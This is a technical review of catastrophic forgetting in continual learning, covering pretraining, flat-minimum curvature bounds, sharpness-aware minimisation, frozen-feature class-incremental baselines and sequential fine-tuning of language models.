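The published image figures appear to understate forgetting for both models, because they seem to average over all five tasks, including the last, which the network has had no chance to forget. Forgetting is usually averaged over only the four earlier tasks, so final accuracy should equal learning accuracy minus four fifths of forgetting. For the from-scratch network on the five image datasets, that gives 44.0 per cent, but Mehta and colleagues report 33.7, which is the learning accuracy of 85.2 minus the full reported forgetting of 51.5. The other image results fit the same pattern to within rounding. Under the usual definition, forgetting on the five image datasets would be about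 64 points for the from-scratch network and 48 for the pretrained one. The ratio between the two doesn't change, and the text figures follow the usual definition.

On the five text datasets, the pretrained model forgot 16.7 points with plain fine-tuning, while the from-scratch model forgot 21.6 points even with replay, a common way to reduce forgetting. The replay stored only one example per class.

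This result did not carry over to the five image datasets. The from-scratch network with replay forgot 35.0 points, slightly fewer than the 38.3 points the pretrained network forgot without replay, although its final accuracy was lower (50.6 per cent against 57.2). A stronger method, which uses a few stored examples to keep the weights in a region where the loss on earlier tasks stays low, brought the from-scratch network to 71.3 per cent. On a varied enough sequence of tasks, a good method can therefore raise accuracy more than pretraining does. Combining the two reached 81.9 per cent.

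### More varied tasks and longer sequences

Mehta and colleagues designed the half-CIFAR sequence to match the five image datasets in number of tasks and classes, but with much more similar images. The pretrained network forgot 7.1 points on the similar tasks and 38.3 on the varied ones, which mixed everyday objects, clothing, printed letters, handwritten digits and house numbers. Replay didn't reduce forgetting on the similar tasks. They therefore question whether splits of a single dataset are useful for studying forgetting in pretrained models. The same doubt applies to the low forgetting that Ramasesh and colleagues measured on splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

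Forgetting also varied between datasets in the same sequence. DistilBERT forgot almost nothing about classifying Wikipedia and news articles, but a good deal about rating Yelp and Amazon reviews. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the articles resemble the books and Wikipedia text used in pretraining, while the reviews are noisier. If so, some of pretraining's benefit on text comes from overlap with the pretraining data, an overlap they removed only for images. Their image filter also targeted only CIFAR-100 classes, while the varied sequence included CIFAR-10, the one image dataset on which the pretrained network started well ahead.

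Mehta and colleagues built a harder test from fifteen text classification tasks, including judging grammar, answering yes-or-no questions, detecting paraphrases and recognising emotions. Each task had roughly 8,000 to 14,000 training examples. They compared DistilBERT with two larger BERT models and with RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT-base but pretrained on more varied text.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Forgetting, 5 tasks | Forgetting, 15 tasks | Final score, 15 tasks | Final score, 15 tasks with replay |
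|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 9.5 | 21.0 | 55.5 | 60.9 |
| BERT-large | 336 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 53.8 | 61.1 |

With five tasks, the larger BERT models forgot less. With fifteen, every model lost around 20 points. The largest lost the most, although it had also learned the tasks best, with a learning accuracy of 75.7 against DistilBERT's 64.4. The results show that pretraining doesn't prevent severe forgetting on a long and varied sequence, but they can't show how much it helped because all of these models were pretrained.

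RoBERTa-base scored slightly higher than BERT-large on both sequences, with about a third of the parameters. Mehta and colleagues infer that varied pretraining data matters more than model size when the tasks are many and diverse. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. On fifteen tasks, the final scores differ by 1.7 points, while the standard deviation across task orders is 3.1 for RoBERTa-base and 1.2 for BERT-large. With replay, BERT-large scores marginally higher. RoBERTa also trained on far more text than BERT, and for longer, so variety is not the only difference between them.

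### The curvature bound

According to the flat-minimum explanation, forgetting depends on how much the Task 1 loss rises as the weights change. Training on Task 1 ends at weights where that loss is low, and training on Task 2 then moves the weights away from that point. If the loss is nearly flat around it, the Task 1 loss rises only a little.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, turned this idea into a bound. Write $w_1$ for the weights after Task 1, $w_2$ for the weights after Task 2, and $\Delta w = w_2 - w_1$ for the change. If the change is small, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the Task 1 loss at the new weights:

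$$L_1(w_2) \approx L_1(w_1) + \Delta w^{\top}\nabla L_1(w_1) + \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} H_1\,\Delta w$$

The second term contains the slope at $w_1$. It is close to zero if training on Task 1 has converged, so it drops out. The third contains the Hessian $H_1$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a change of a given length, this term is largest when the weights move in the most sharply curved direction. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in that direction (the largest eigenvalue of $H_1$), then

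$$\text{rise in Task 1 loss} \;\approx\; \frac{\Delta w^{\top} H_1\,\Delta w}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

The Task 1 loss therefore rises by at most about half the curvature times the squared distance the weights move. If the squared distance is 0.25, the loss can rise by at most about ½ × 8 × 0.25 = 1.0 with a curvature of 8, and by at most about 0.1 with a curvature of 0.8.

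The approximation gets worse as the weights move further. In *PLATE* (2026), a method for fine-tuning with small added modules, the same bound includes an error term that grows with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance multiplies the main term by four and the error term by eight.

The bound also assumes the weights move in the direction of highest curvature, but they may move in one that raises the loss very little. In a network with two weights, for example, the loss might have a curvature of 8 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.5 would raise the loss by 1.0, while moving the second by 0.5 would raise it by 0.0125. The bound is the same in both cases because the distance and the maximum curvature are the same.

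Mirzadeh and colleagues expected the weight changes from Task 2 to point in essentially random directions relative to the curvature of Task 1. In a network with millions of weights, a random direction almost never lines up with the few sharp ones, so the bound would be very loose. But Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the directions and found that nearly 10 per cent of the weight change, by squared length, lay along the sharpest 0.06 per cent of directions. The change caused about a thousand times more forgetting than a random change of the same size, which did almost no harm. The alignment appeared even when the first task was classifying images and the second was judging the sentiment of sentences.

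Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to training on the first task, which leaves the weight matrices dominated by a few strong directions. The old task's sharp directions and the new task's gradients both pass through those matrices, so they end up in the same small subspace. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move, how curved the loss is and how closely the movement lines up with the curvature. Pretraining could reduce forgetting by changing any of the three.

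There is some direct evidence that flatness helps. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on two tasks of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. They used either ordinary settings or settings chosen to reach wide minima, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Forgetting of the first task was 19.4 with ordinary settings on both tasks, 12.5 with wide-minimum settings on only the second, 4.8 with them on only the first, and 1.6 with them on both. The first task's settings mattered most, as the bound predicts. But the wide-minimum settings also tend to keep the weights small, which shortens the distance between the two solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

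### Measured sharpness

Mehta and colleagues looked for this flatness in their own models. They first plotted the Task 1 loss on a plane through the weights each model had after each of its first three tasks. On the five image datasets, the pretrained and from-scratch networks moved about the same distance, but the Task 1 loss rose much more for the from-scratch network. The loss also rose more gradually for the pretrained model along a straight line from its Task 1 weights to its later weights.

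These plots follow the direction in which the weights moved, so they avoid the problem of worst-case directions. However, the loss at the end of each line is the model's forgetting, measured in loss instead of accuracy, so a lower line for the pretrained model is partly the same result it is meant to explain.

They then measured sharpness with a number. They defined a small box around the weights, searched inside it for the point with the highest loss, and calculated

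$$\phi = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{highest in box}} - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}$$

A flat minimum gives a low number. The table shows this number averaged over all the tasks in each sequence, for a small box and one twice as large.

| Task sequence | From scratch, small box | Pretrained, small box | From scratch, large box | Pretrained, large box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image datasets | 2.1 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
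| Half of CIFAR-100 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 2.3 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| Five text datasets | 32.7 | 28.3 | 213.6 | 129.0 |
| Yahoo question topics | 10.4 | 8.8 | 53.2 | 43.0 |

Only the gap between the two models within a row is informative, because the image and text rows come from different searches. For the ResNet, the search covered 100 random directions. That gave extremely small values for DistilBERT, so its search covered all 66 million weights, with boxes a tenth of the size.

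The pretrained minima were ten to thirty times flatter on images, but on text they were only about 15 per cent flatter in the small box and 20 to 40 per cent flatter in the large one. Yet pretraining cut forgetting by more than half on both text sequences. If the two text models moved the same distance, the bound would suggest a much smaller benefit. The mismatch is reversed on the five image datasets, where sharpness fell roughly twentyfold but forgetting fell by only a quarter.

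None of this strictly contradicts the bound, which is only an upper limit and concerns loss rather than accuracy. But measured sharpness poorly predicts how much pretraining helps, and on text it leaves most of the benefit unexplained. Some of the rest might come from lower overlap between the representations of different tasks, the explanation that Ramasesh and colleagues favour.

### Making minima flatter on purpose

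If flatness causes retention, making a model's minima flatter should reduce its forgetting. Mehta and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find weights surrounded by a region of low loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. These two gradient calculations per step roughly double the computation needed for training.

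On the five image datasets, SAM cut forgetting from 51.5 to 40.6 points for the from-scratch network and from 38.3 to 25.6 for the pretrained one, without reducing learning accuracy. The from-scratch network's measured sharpness fell from 2.1 to 0.7, consistent with the flat-minimum explanation. The pretrained network's sharpness stayed at 0.1 in the small box and rose from 0.2 to 0.3 in the large box. SAM therefore reduced the pretrained network's forgetting by a third without making its minima measurably flatter. Either the measure doesn't capture the kind of flatness that matters, or SAM also helps in some other way.

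In another experiment, Mehta and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 networks to read house numbers, using SAM to reach a flat minimum and another optimiser to reach a sharp one. Both kinds of network were about 92 per cent accurate, but the largest curvature was 339 in the flat networks and 1,417 in the sharp ones. The networks then learned handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each, over 25 random sequences. The comparison also included networks with random weights, some of which an algorithm had rescaled, without using real data, to start in a smoother region.

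| Starting weights | Forgetting, ordinary training | Forgetting, SAM during the task sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Random, rescaled for smoothness | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Pretrained, sharp minimum | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Pretrained, flat minimum | 4.3 | 2.0 |

This comparison is the most direct test of whether flat pretraining reduces forgetting. Flat pretraining reduced it more than sharp pretraining did, and all the pretrained networks learned the tasks about equally well. But sharp pretraining alone removed 10 of the 17.6 points of forgetting, and making it flat removed only another 3.3, so most of the benefit came from something both kinds of pretraining shared. Part of that may be overlap between the pretraining data and the tasks, since a network trained to read house numbers has already learned to recognize the ten digits. The results varied a lot between sequences, with standard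 deviations of 7.6 points for the sharp networks and 4.7 for the flat ones.

### Pretraining language models toward flat minima

In 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon University tested the same mechanism on language models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They measured forgetting as how much worse a model predicts general web text after fine-tuning on something else. Every model in the study was pretrained, so it tests whether flat minima protect what a model learned in pretraining, but not whether pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch.

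The team pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens (pieces of words), using either SAM or AdamW, the standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared the models at the same loss on the new data. When a 60-million-parameter model learned computer code, its loss on the pretraining text rose by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM. This was SAM's largest advantage. Its smallest was in fine-tuning on instructions, perhaps because that dataset is closest to the pretraining text.

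Before fine-tuning, the SAM models predicted the pretraining text no better than the others, and sometimes slightly worse. SAM might therefore just slow learning and act like shorter pretraining, which can itself make a model forget less. To rule this out, the team compared models with equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less.

Changes to pretraining that took less computation had similar effects. A higher peak learning rate reduced forgetting, and so did shortening the final phase in which the learning rate falls. The base model was best when this phase took up 20 per cent of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5 per cent, the shortest length tested. Using SAM only during this phase kept much of the benefit and added about 10 per cent to the computation.

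The team also tried using SAM late in training on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens with SAM or AdamW, then fine-tuned both versions and measured the drop in their average score on ten benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2 for AdamW. SAM reduced the drop by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on the MetaMath maths problems, by 22 per cent after a second maths dataset and by 35 per cent after instructions. It did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on text about music.

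The study also checked the reasoning behind the bound by comparing the 60-million-parameter models' actual loss after fine-tuning with the prediction from the quadratic term, using the actual change in the weights. The prediction was usually too high. It was close at small fine-tuning learning rates and became looser as the learning rate or the amount of pretraining grew. The curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower in the SAM models at every amount of pretraining, and a higher peak learning rate also lowered it. This is better support than the earlier sharpness scores because it measures curvature in the direction the weights move during fine-tuning. That direction still depends on the model, so the curvature is specific to each pairing of model and fine-tuning task.

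### Does pretraining itself lead to flat minima?

Curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with the amount of pretraining, even with SAM. This complicates the idea that pretraining helps because it ends in a flat minimum. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tracked sharpness in language models of 93 and 170 million parameters. Sharpness was very low at the random starting weights, jumped after the first update and then fell early in training. Later it depended on batch size, with smaller batches leading to wider minima.

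Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, followed a much larger model, OLMo-2 7B, through its saved checkpoints. They measured sharpness by how far the weights can move along the training direction before the loss rises. Sharpness fell quickly at first, then climbed throughout the rest of pretraining. This rise would be expected as the learning rate falls, because large steps are unstable in sharp regions and smaller steps allow the model to return to them. The same effect may explain why a short final phase reduced forgetting in the Carnegie Mellon experiments.

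These results show that long pretraining doesn't guarantee a flat minimum and that the training recipe has a large effect. They don't refute Mehta and colleagues, who measured the flatness of the minima a model reaches on new tasks, not the flatness of the pretraining loss.

Kalra and colleagues also measured the curvature of the pretraining loss along the updates from new training data. When the new data were mostly maths, the pretraining loss was about ten times sharper in that direction than the losses on other tasks. Mixing in more of the original web text, a form of replay, made the pretraining loss flatter. They then trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures. Scores on school maths problems improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but general knowledge got worse. The best compromise was about 60 per cent web text, close to the 70 per cent suggested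 by the curvature measurements.

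## Class-incremental image tasks and the frozen-feature baseline

In most of the experiments discussed so far, the model knew which task each image came from. In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all the classes it has seen. The evidence here is harder to interpret because pretrained models still finish with much higher accuracy than from-scratch models but often forget more by the usual measure. A simple classifier on frozen features can also match models that keep training, so a high score may reflect good pretraining more than resistance to forgetting.

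### Unequal gains from pretraining

Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022) tested up to eleven methods on datasets split into 20 tasks in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?*. In most experiments the network saw each new image only once, and methods with a memory could store 1,000 images. The methods included plain replay, as well as iCaRL and SCR, which also store images but classify a new image by comparing its features with the average for each class. GDumb trains only at the end, on the stored images. LwF stores no images and penalises changes in the model's outputs, A-GEM uses stored images to restrict the gradient, and EWC++ is an online version of EWC.

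The table compares a from-scratch ResNet-18 with one pretrained on ImageNet. CUB-200 contains photos of 200 bird species, with about 30 training images each.

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy, from scratch | CIFAR-100 accuracy, pretrained | CUB-200 accuracy, from scratch | CUB-200 accuracy, pretrained | CIFAR-100 forgetting, from scratch | CIFAR-100 forgetting, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
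| Replay | 9.1 | 43.7 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 52.1 | 50.2 |
| iCaRL | 14.3 | 56.6 | 1.8 | 40.0 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| SCR | 25.8 | 51.9 | 5.6 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| GDumb | 9.8 | 46.8 | 4.5 | 38.6 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| LwF | 8.4 | 23.4 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 8.8 | −2.1 |
| A-GEM | 3.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 59.2 | 90.1 |
| EWC++ | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 89.4 |

Random guessing on CUB-200 scores 0.5 per cent, and no method trained from scratch scored above 6. Pretraining raised the accuracy of every method in the table, but by very different amounts. Replay and LwF had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 from scratch, yet pretraining added 35 points to replay and 15 to LwF. Lee and colleagues conclude that the methods which constrain training least, mostly replay methods, gain the most. Pretraining also changed the rankings. SCR beat iCaRL by more than 11 points on CIFAR-100 from scratch but lost to it by almost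 5 with pretraining.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The from-scratch network had fewer channels and a learning rate ten times higher, and it trained on CIFAR images at their original size, while the pretrained network received enlarged images. The kind of pretraining also mattered. With plain replay, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels reached 50.9 per cent on CIFAR-100, and the same architecture pretrained with the self-supervised method SimCLR reached 37.0 per cent. With LwF, the SimCLR network scored 3.4 per cent, below the from-scratch ResNet-18.

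With EWC++, the pretrained network forgot 89.4 points and the from-scratch network only 2.2. This gap is weak evidence against the claim that pretrained models forget less, because the from-scratch network finished at 1 per cent on 100 classes, which is chance, and so had almost nothing to forget. The pretrained network learned each task to around 90 per cent and then lost nearly all of it. Neither number is a good measure of how well pretrained weights withstand training, though the pretrained network's loss does show that pretraining alone gives little protection here.

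### The 91 per cent figure and self-supervised fine-tuning

The introduction to the study reports that a supervised ResNet-50 forgot 91.12 per cent, against 17.99 per cent for a SimCLR ResNet-50 fine-tuned with self-supervision. It doesn't say which method or how many passes over the data produced these figures, and neither figure appears in the paper's tables. In the tables, the supervised ResNet-50 with replay forgot 42.9 points after one pass over each task and 51.0 after five. The closest match to 91.12 is 90.3, for A-GEM with one pass. The 91.12 figure therefore probably comes from a method that does little to protect old classes, and it shouldn't be treated as typical of pretrained networks.

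Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on the incoming images with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. At the end of each task, they fitted a classifier on the stored, labelled images. In their tables, forgetting with five passes was 20.3 points, against 51.0 for supervised fine-tuning with replay.

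However, the self-supervised network forgot less partly because it had learned less. Its final accuracy was also lower, at 34.7 per cent against 44.2 for the supervised network. The identity that links final accuracy to learning and forgetting implies that it scored only about 54 per cent on each task just after learning it, while the supervised network scored about 93.

### Nearest-class-mean classification

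In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether continual training was needed at all. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and kept its weights frozen.

1. Run each training image $x$ through the network and record its features $h(x)$, the activations just below the output layer.
2. Average the features of all training images in class $k$ to get the class mean $\mu_k$. Store the mean and discard the images.
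3. When a new task arrives, compute means for its classes and add them to the list, leaving the old ones alone.
4. Give a test image the label of the class whose mean lies closest to its features.

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{x \in C_k} h(x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_k \lVert h(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of training images in class $k$. Suppose a network has two features, with a mean of (3, 1) for cats and (1, 4) for trucks. A cat photo with features (2, 2) is at a squared distance of 2 from the cat mean and 5 from the truck mean, so the classifier labels it correctly. A second task then adds cows, with a mean of (2, 3). The photo's squared distance to the cow mean is 1, so the classifier now labels it a cow. Task 1 accuracy therefore drops in the accuracy matrix, although nothing stored about cats has changed.

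Janson and colleagues compared this classifier with methods that started from the same pretrained transformer. L2P learns a pool of prompts, small vectors that it adds to the frozen transformer's input. The figures are final accuracy in per cent, with no stored images.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ten tasks | Five different image datasets | ImageNet-R, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 33.6 | 20.1 | 28.9 |
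| EWC | 47.0 | 50.9 | 35.0 |
| L2P | 83.8 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| Frozen features, nearest class mean | 83.7 | 79.8 | 55.6 |
| Joint training | 90.9 | 93.9 | 79.1 |

On CIFAR-100, averaging features did as well as L2P and far better than fine-tuning. It did somewhat worse than L2P on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as cartoons, graffiti and origami. On CORe50, a domain-incremental set of objects filmed in different surroundings, it reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, against 78.3 for L2P.

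In the fine-tuning row, the pretrained transformer forgot 86.9 points on CIFAR-100. A transformer of about the same size lost only 1.8 per cent per task in the task-incremental version that Ramasesh and colleagues ran. The training schedules differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the class-incremental setting, where the model has to choose among all 100 classes.

These results give reason to doubt this whole line of research. If a trivial classifier on frozen features does as well as a method that trains continually, the benchmark score mainly measures how well the pretrained features already separate the test classes. A good score is then not evidence that pretrained weights resist forgetting, because the model may not have needed to learn anything that could overwrite them.

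### RanPAC

The nearest-mean classifier uses frozen features crudely. In *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) found that the means of different classes often point in similar directions, which makes distances to them unreliable. Their method corrects for this without changing the pretrained weights.

RanPAC multiplies an image's 768 features $f$ by a fixed random matrix $W$ to get 10,000 numbers, then applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, such as setting negative values to zero. The result $h = \phi(W^{\top} f)$ contains combinations of the original features, which make the classes easier to separate with a linear classifier. Without the nonlinear step, the projection gave no gain.

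As images arrive, the method updates two running sums: $G$, the sum of $hh^{\top}$ over all images, and $c_y$, the sum of $h$ over the images of class $y$. It then scores a test image for each class by

$$s_y = h^{\top}(G + \lambda I)^{-1} c_y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. This is the exact solution of a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so the final classifier is the same as if all the data had arrived at once. Old and new classes therefore meet in the classifier even though no old image remains.

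RanPAC also has an optional preliminary step that trains a small set of added parameters on the first task, to adapt the features to the new kind of image, and then freezes them. The table shows RanPAC with and without this step and compares both versions with *SLCA* (2023), which fine-tunes the whole transformer throughout the sequence at a low learning rate and then corrects the classifier.

| Dataset | Nearest class mean | RanPAC, fully frozen | RanPAC, adapted on first task | SLCA | Joint fine-tuning |
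|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| CUB-200 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 86.6 |
| Cars | 37.7 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 67.7 | 86.9 |

The fully frozen version of RanPAC lost to SLCA, which fine-tunes continually, on every dataset except CUB-200, where SLCA trained on fewer images. RanPAC beat SLCA on the other three only after adapting to the first task. The sceptical argument therefore holds in a slightly weaker form, in which a model that trains briefly on the first task and then stops does as well as one that trains throughout.

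Accuracy in identifying car models depended on the classifier as well as the features. Classifying by class means reached only 37.7 per cent, while RanPAC reached 66.0 per cent with the same pretrained features. Joint fine-tuning reached 86.9 per cent, so the frozen features lacked information that training could have added.

### Has continual training overtaken frozen features?

In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (2024), Thede, Roth and colleagues studied methods that train only prompts or other small additions to a pretrained model. When they removed L2P's mechanism for choosing different prompts for different images, which was meant to reduce forgetting, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 85.0 to 86.5 per cent. A single set of prompts matched or beat most of the more elaborate methods. The researchers attribute much of this to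 the small number of trainable parameters, which limits both learning and forgetting. But in many of their comparisons, training on the whole sequence of tasks still beat adapting only to the first.

Other work also suggests that further training of a pretrained model helps more on unfamiliar data. In *PECTP* (2024), continual prompt training beat class means on seven benchmarks, most clearly where the test data did not overlap with the pretraining data. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on image-caption pairs, helped little on CIFAR-100 but a lot on car models.

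The newest comparison again favours frozen features. In *TAP*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) kept CLIP frozen and stored the mean and covariance (the spread around the mean) of each class's features. They blended each covariance with a shared average, because 30 or even 500 images are too few to estimate it well, and combined the result with CLIP's text descriptions of the classes. Gradient training adjusted only a handful of weights on those descriptions. They ran every method on the same tasks, and the table gives final accuracy after the tenth.

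| Dataset | Class means | Best continual adaptation method | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.6 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| ObjectNet | 40.1 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| Aircraft | 47.9 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Cars | 87.4 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

TAP came first on all nine datasets. Current continual methods beat plain class means by 3 to 13 points in the table, so the 2022 baseline is no longer a good reason to dismiss them, but they don't beat a careful classifier on the same frozen features. On ImageNet-R, image statistics reached 81.3 per cent even without text, which is above the best adaptation method. TAP trained in 161 seconds on that dataset, while two of its rivals took 1,729 and 2,410 seconds. The margins are small on some datasets, and all the runs used the same ordering of the classes.

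Frozen statistics are also limited in principle. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) point out in *Continual Learning without Continual Training* that one summary per class can't represent a class that looks different across domains. For example, a disease may produce different image features at two hospitals, and the mean could match neither. They propose storing examples for a frozen model to use, which keeps the weights fixed but takes more storage.

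### Overlap between pretraining and test classes

Frozen features would do well if pretraining had already covered the test classes. Lee and colleagues tested this with Mini-ImageNet, whose 100 classes all come from the ImageNet collection used for pretraining. CIFAR-100 has the same number of classes and of training images per class, and replay trained from scratch scored about 9 per cent on both datasets. Pretraining raised replay's score by 48 points on Mini-ImageNet and 35 on CIFAR-100, and iCaRL's by 61 and 42. Full class overlap therefore seems to add 14 to 18 points, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the size of the original photos.

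CIFAR-100 isn't a clean comparison either. According to *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. They pretrained a network on the remaining 611, a stricter filter than that of Mehta and colleagues, who removed 267 classes. Such filtering isn't practical for CLIP. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) found that a frozen CLIP beat the continual learning methods of the time, but warned that CLIP may have seen some of the test classes in pretraining.

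Weaker or more distant pretraining removes much of the advantage. In *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (2023), existing prompt methods failed when the pretraining classes were far from the later tasks. The experiment replaced ImageNet-21k with the much smaller Tiny-ImageNet, so it changed the amount of pretraining data as well as its overlap with the later tasks. In *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025), ImageNet pretraining even slightly reduced one method's accuracy on cars, aircraft and pets, perhaps because general features blur the small differences between similar vehicles or breeds.

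Overlap inflates the benefit of pretraining but probably doesn't account for all of it. The frozen CLIP features distinguished 100 aircraft variants with 64.6 per cent accuracy, and general web images rarely come with such precise labels.

### Old and new classes never seen together

Class-incremental scores also include errors that have nothing to do with lost knowledge. As a control, Janson and colleagues froze the pretrained transformer and trained only an output layer on top, one task after another. It reached 17.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and forgot 59.1 points, although the features never changed. Classifying by class means reached 83.7 per cent with the same features. Training on new classes alone pushes the output layer towards always choosing them, because an old class is never the right answer during that training.

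Accuracy also falls without such damage to the classifier. On the aircraft images, Wang and colleagues report that the class-mean classifier averaged 58.5 per cent accuracy over all ten stages and finished at 47.9 per cent. Neither the network nor the stored means had changed, so the decline came from having more classes to tell apart.

Training can also miss features that would have separated the classes. Hess and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images, and tested whether it could tell odd from even in noisy images. Even when they kept a copy of the network from each stage, so that nothing was forgotten, the copies did worse than a network trained on both tasks together. Preventing forgetting could not have closed this gap, because the network had never learned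 the missing ability.

### Damage to the features or to the output layer

One way to separate these effects is to replace the output layer after training with a new one fitted on the trained features. If accuracy recovers, the features still held the information. Lee and colleagues did this with replay on CIFAR-100, fitting a new classifier on the stored images at the end of each task. Forgetting was 29.1 points, against 42.9 with the original classifier. They describe the test network as a ResNet-18, but 42.9 is the result for ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 figure is 50.2, so the true reduction may be 21 points instead of 14.

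They infer that training the features causes only a minor part of the forgetting, and that training the features and classifier together causes most of it. Their numbers don't support that, because more than half of the forgetting remained after they refit the classifier. But the remaining part is not all damage to the features, because the new classifier had about ten stored images per class to learn from and had to distinguish more classes as the sequence went on.

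*A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) also found that forgetting happens largely in the later layers. Yoon and colleagues, in *Continual Learners are Incremental Model Generalizers* (2023), used continually trained networks as starting points for new tasks and found that their features often transferred better as training went on, even while the networks forgot earlier tasks. Together with the refit result, this suggests that later training can reduce a network's accuracy on old classes while leaving its general features usable, or even improving them.

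A refit needs labelled examples of the old classes, which a real system may no longer have. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) explains that stored class means don't solve the problem once the network trains further, because they describe features the network no longer produces. Information that survives in the features may therefore be unusable in practice. Freezing the network avoids this mismatch, which is a large part of why it works so well.

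### Feature reuse as a form of retention

If pretrained models forget less because their features need little change, then frozen features are the extreme case of this claim and support it, contrary to the sceptical argument. A from-scratch model can't use this strategy, since it has no good features to freeze. McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends entirely on a good feature extractor and would probably be weaker with networks trained from scratch.

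Pretraining makes it possible to add classes to a system without losing the old ones, with little or no further training. But that doesn't mean pretrained weights can be trained further without harm. A pretrained transformer scored 83.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 when frozen but 33.6 per cent after sequential fine-tuning, and only part of that loss came from the output layer.

The two claims lead to different predictions only where frozen features fall short. On the car dataset, a model has to change its features to approach the 86.9 per cent that joint fine-tuning reaches, and SLCA, which changed its features throughout the sequence, reached only 67.7 per cent. Janson and colleagues call for benchmarks of this kind, hard enough and different enough from the pretraining data that a method must add to its representations to do well.

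## Language models fine-tuned on one task after another

An image classifier in the class-incremental setting fails partly because its output layer comes to favor new classes over old ones. A generative language model uses the same vocabulary for every task, and a written instruction, such as a request to simplify a sentence, specifies the task. One might therefore expect a pretrained language model to retain its earlier tasks fairly easily.

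Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, taught a model eight new tasks in a row and found that it kept nearly all its earlier abilities. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained other models on five of the same tasks and found that their general abilities fell sharply, especially in larger models. The main reason for the difference is probably replay, which only the first study used throughout.

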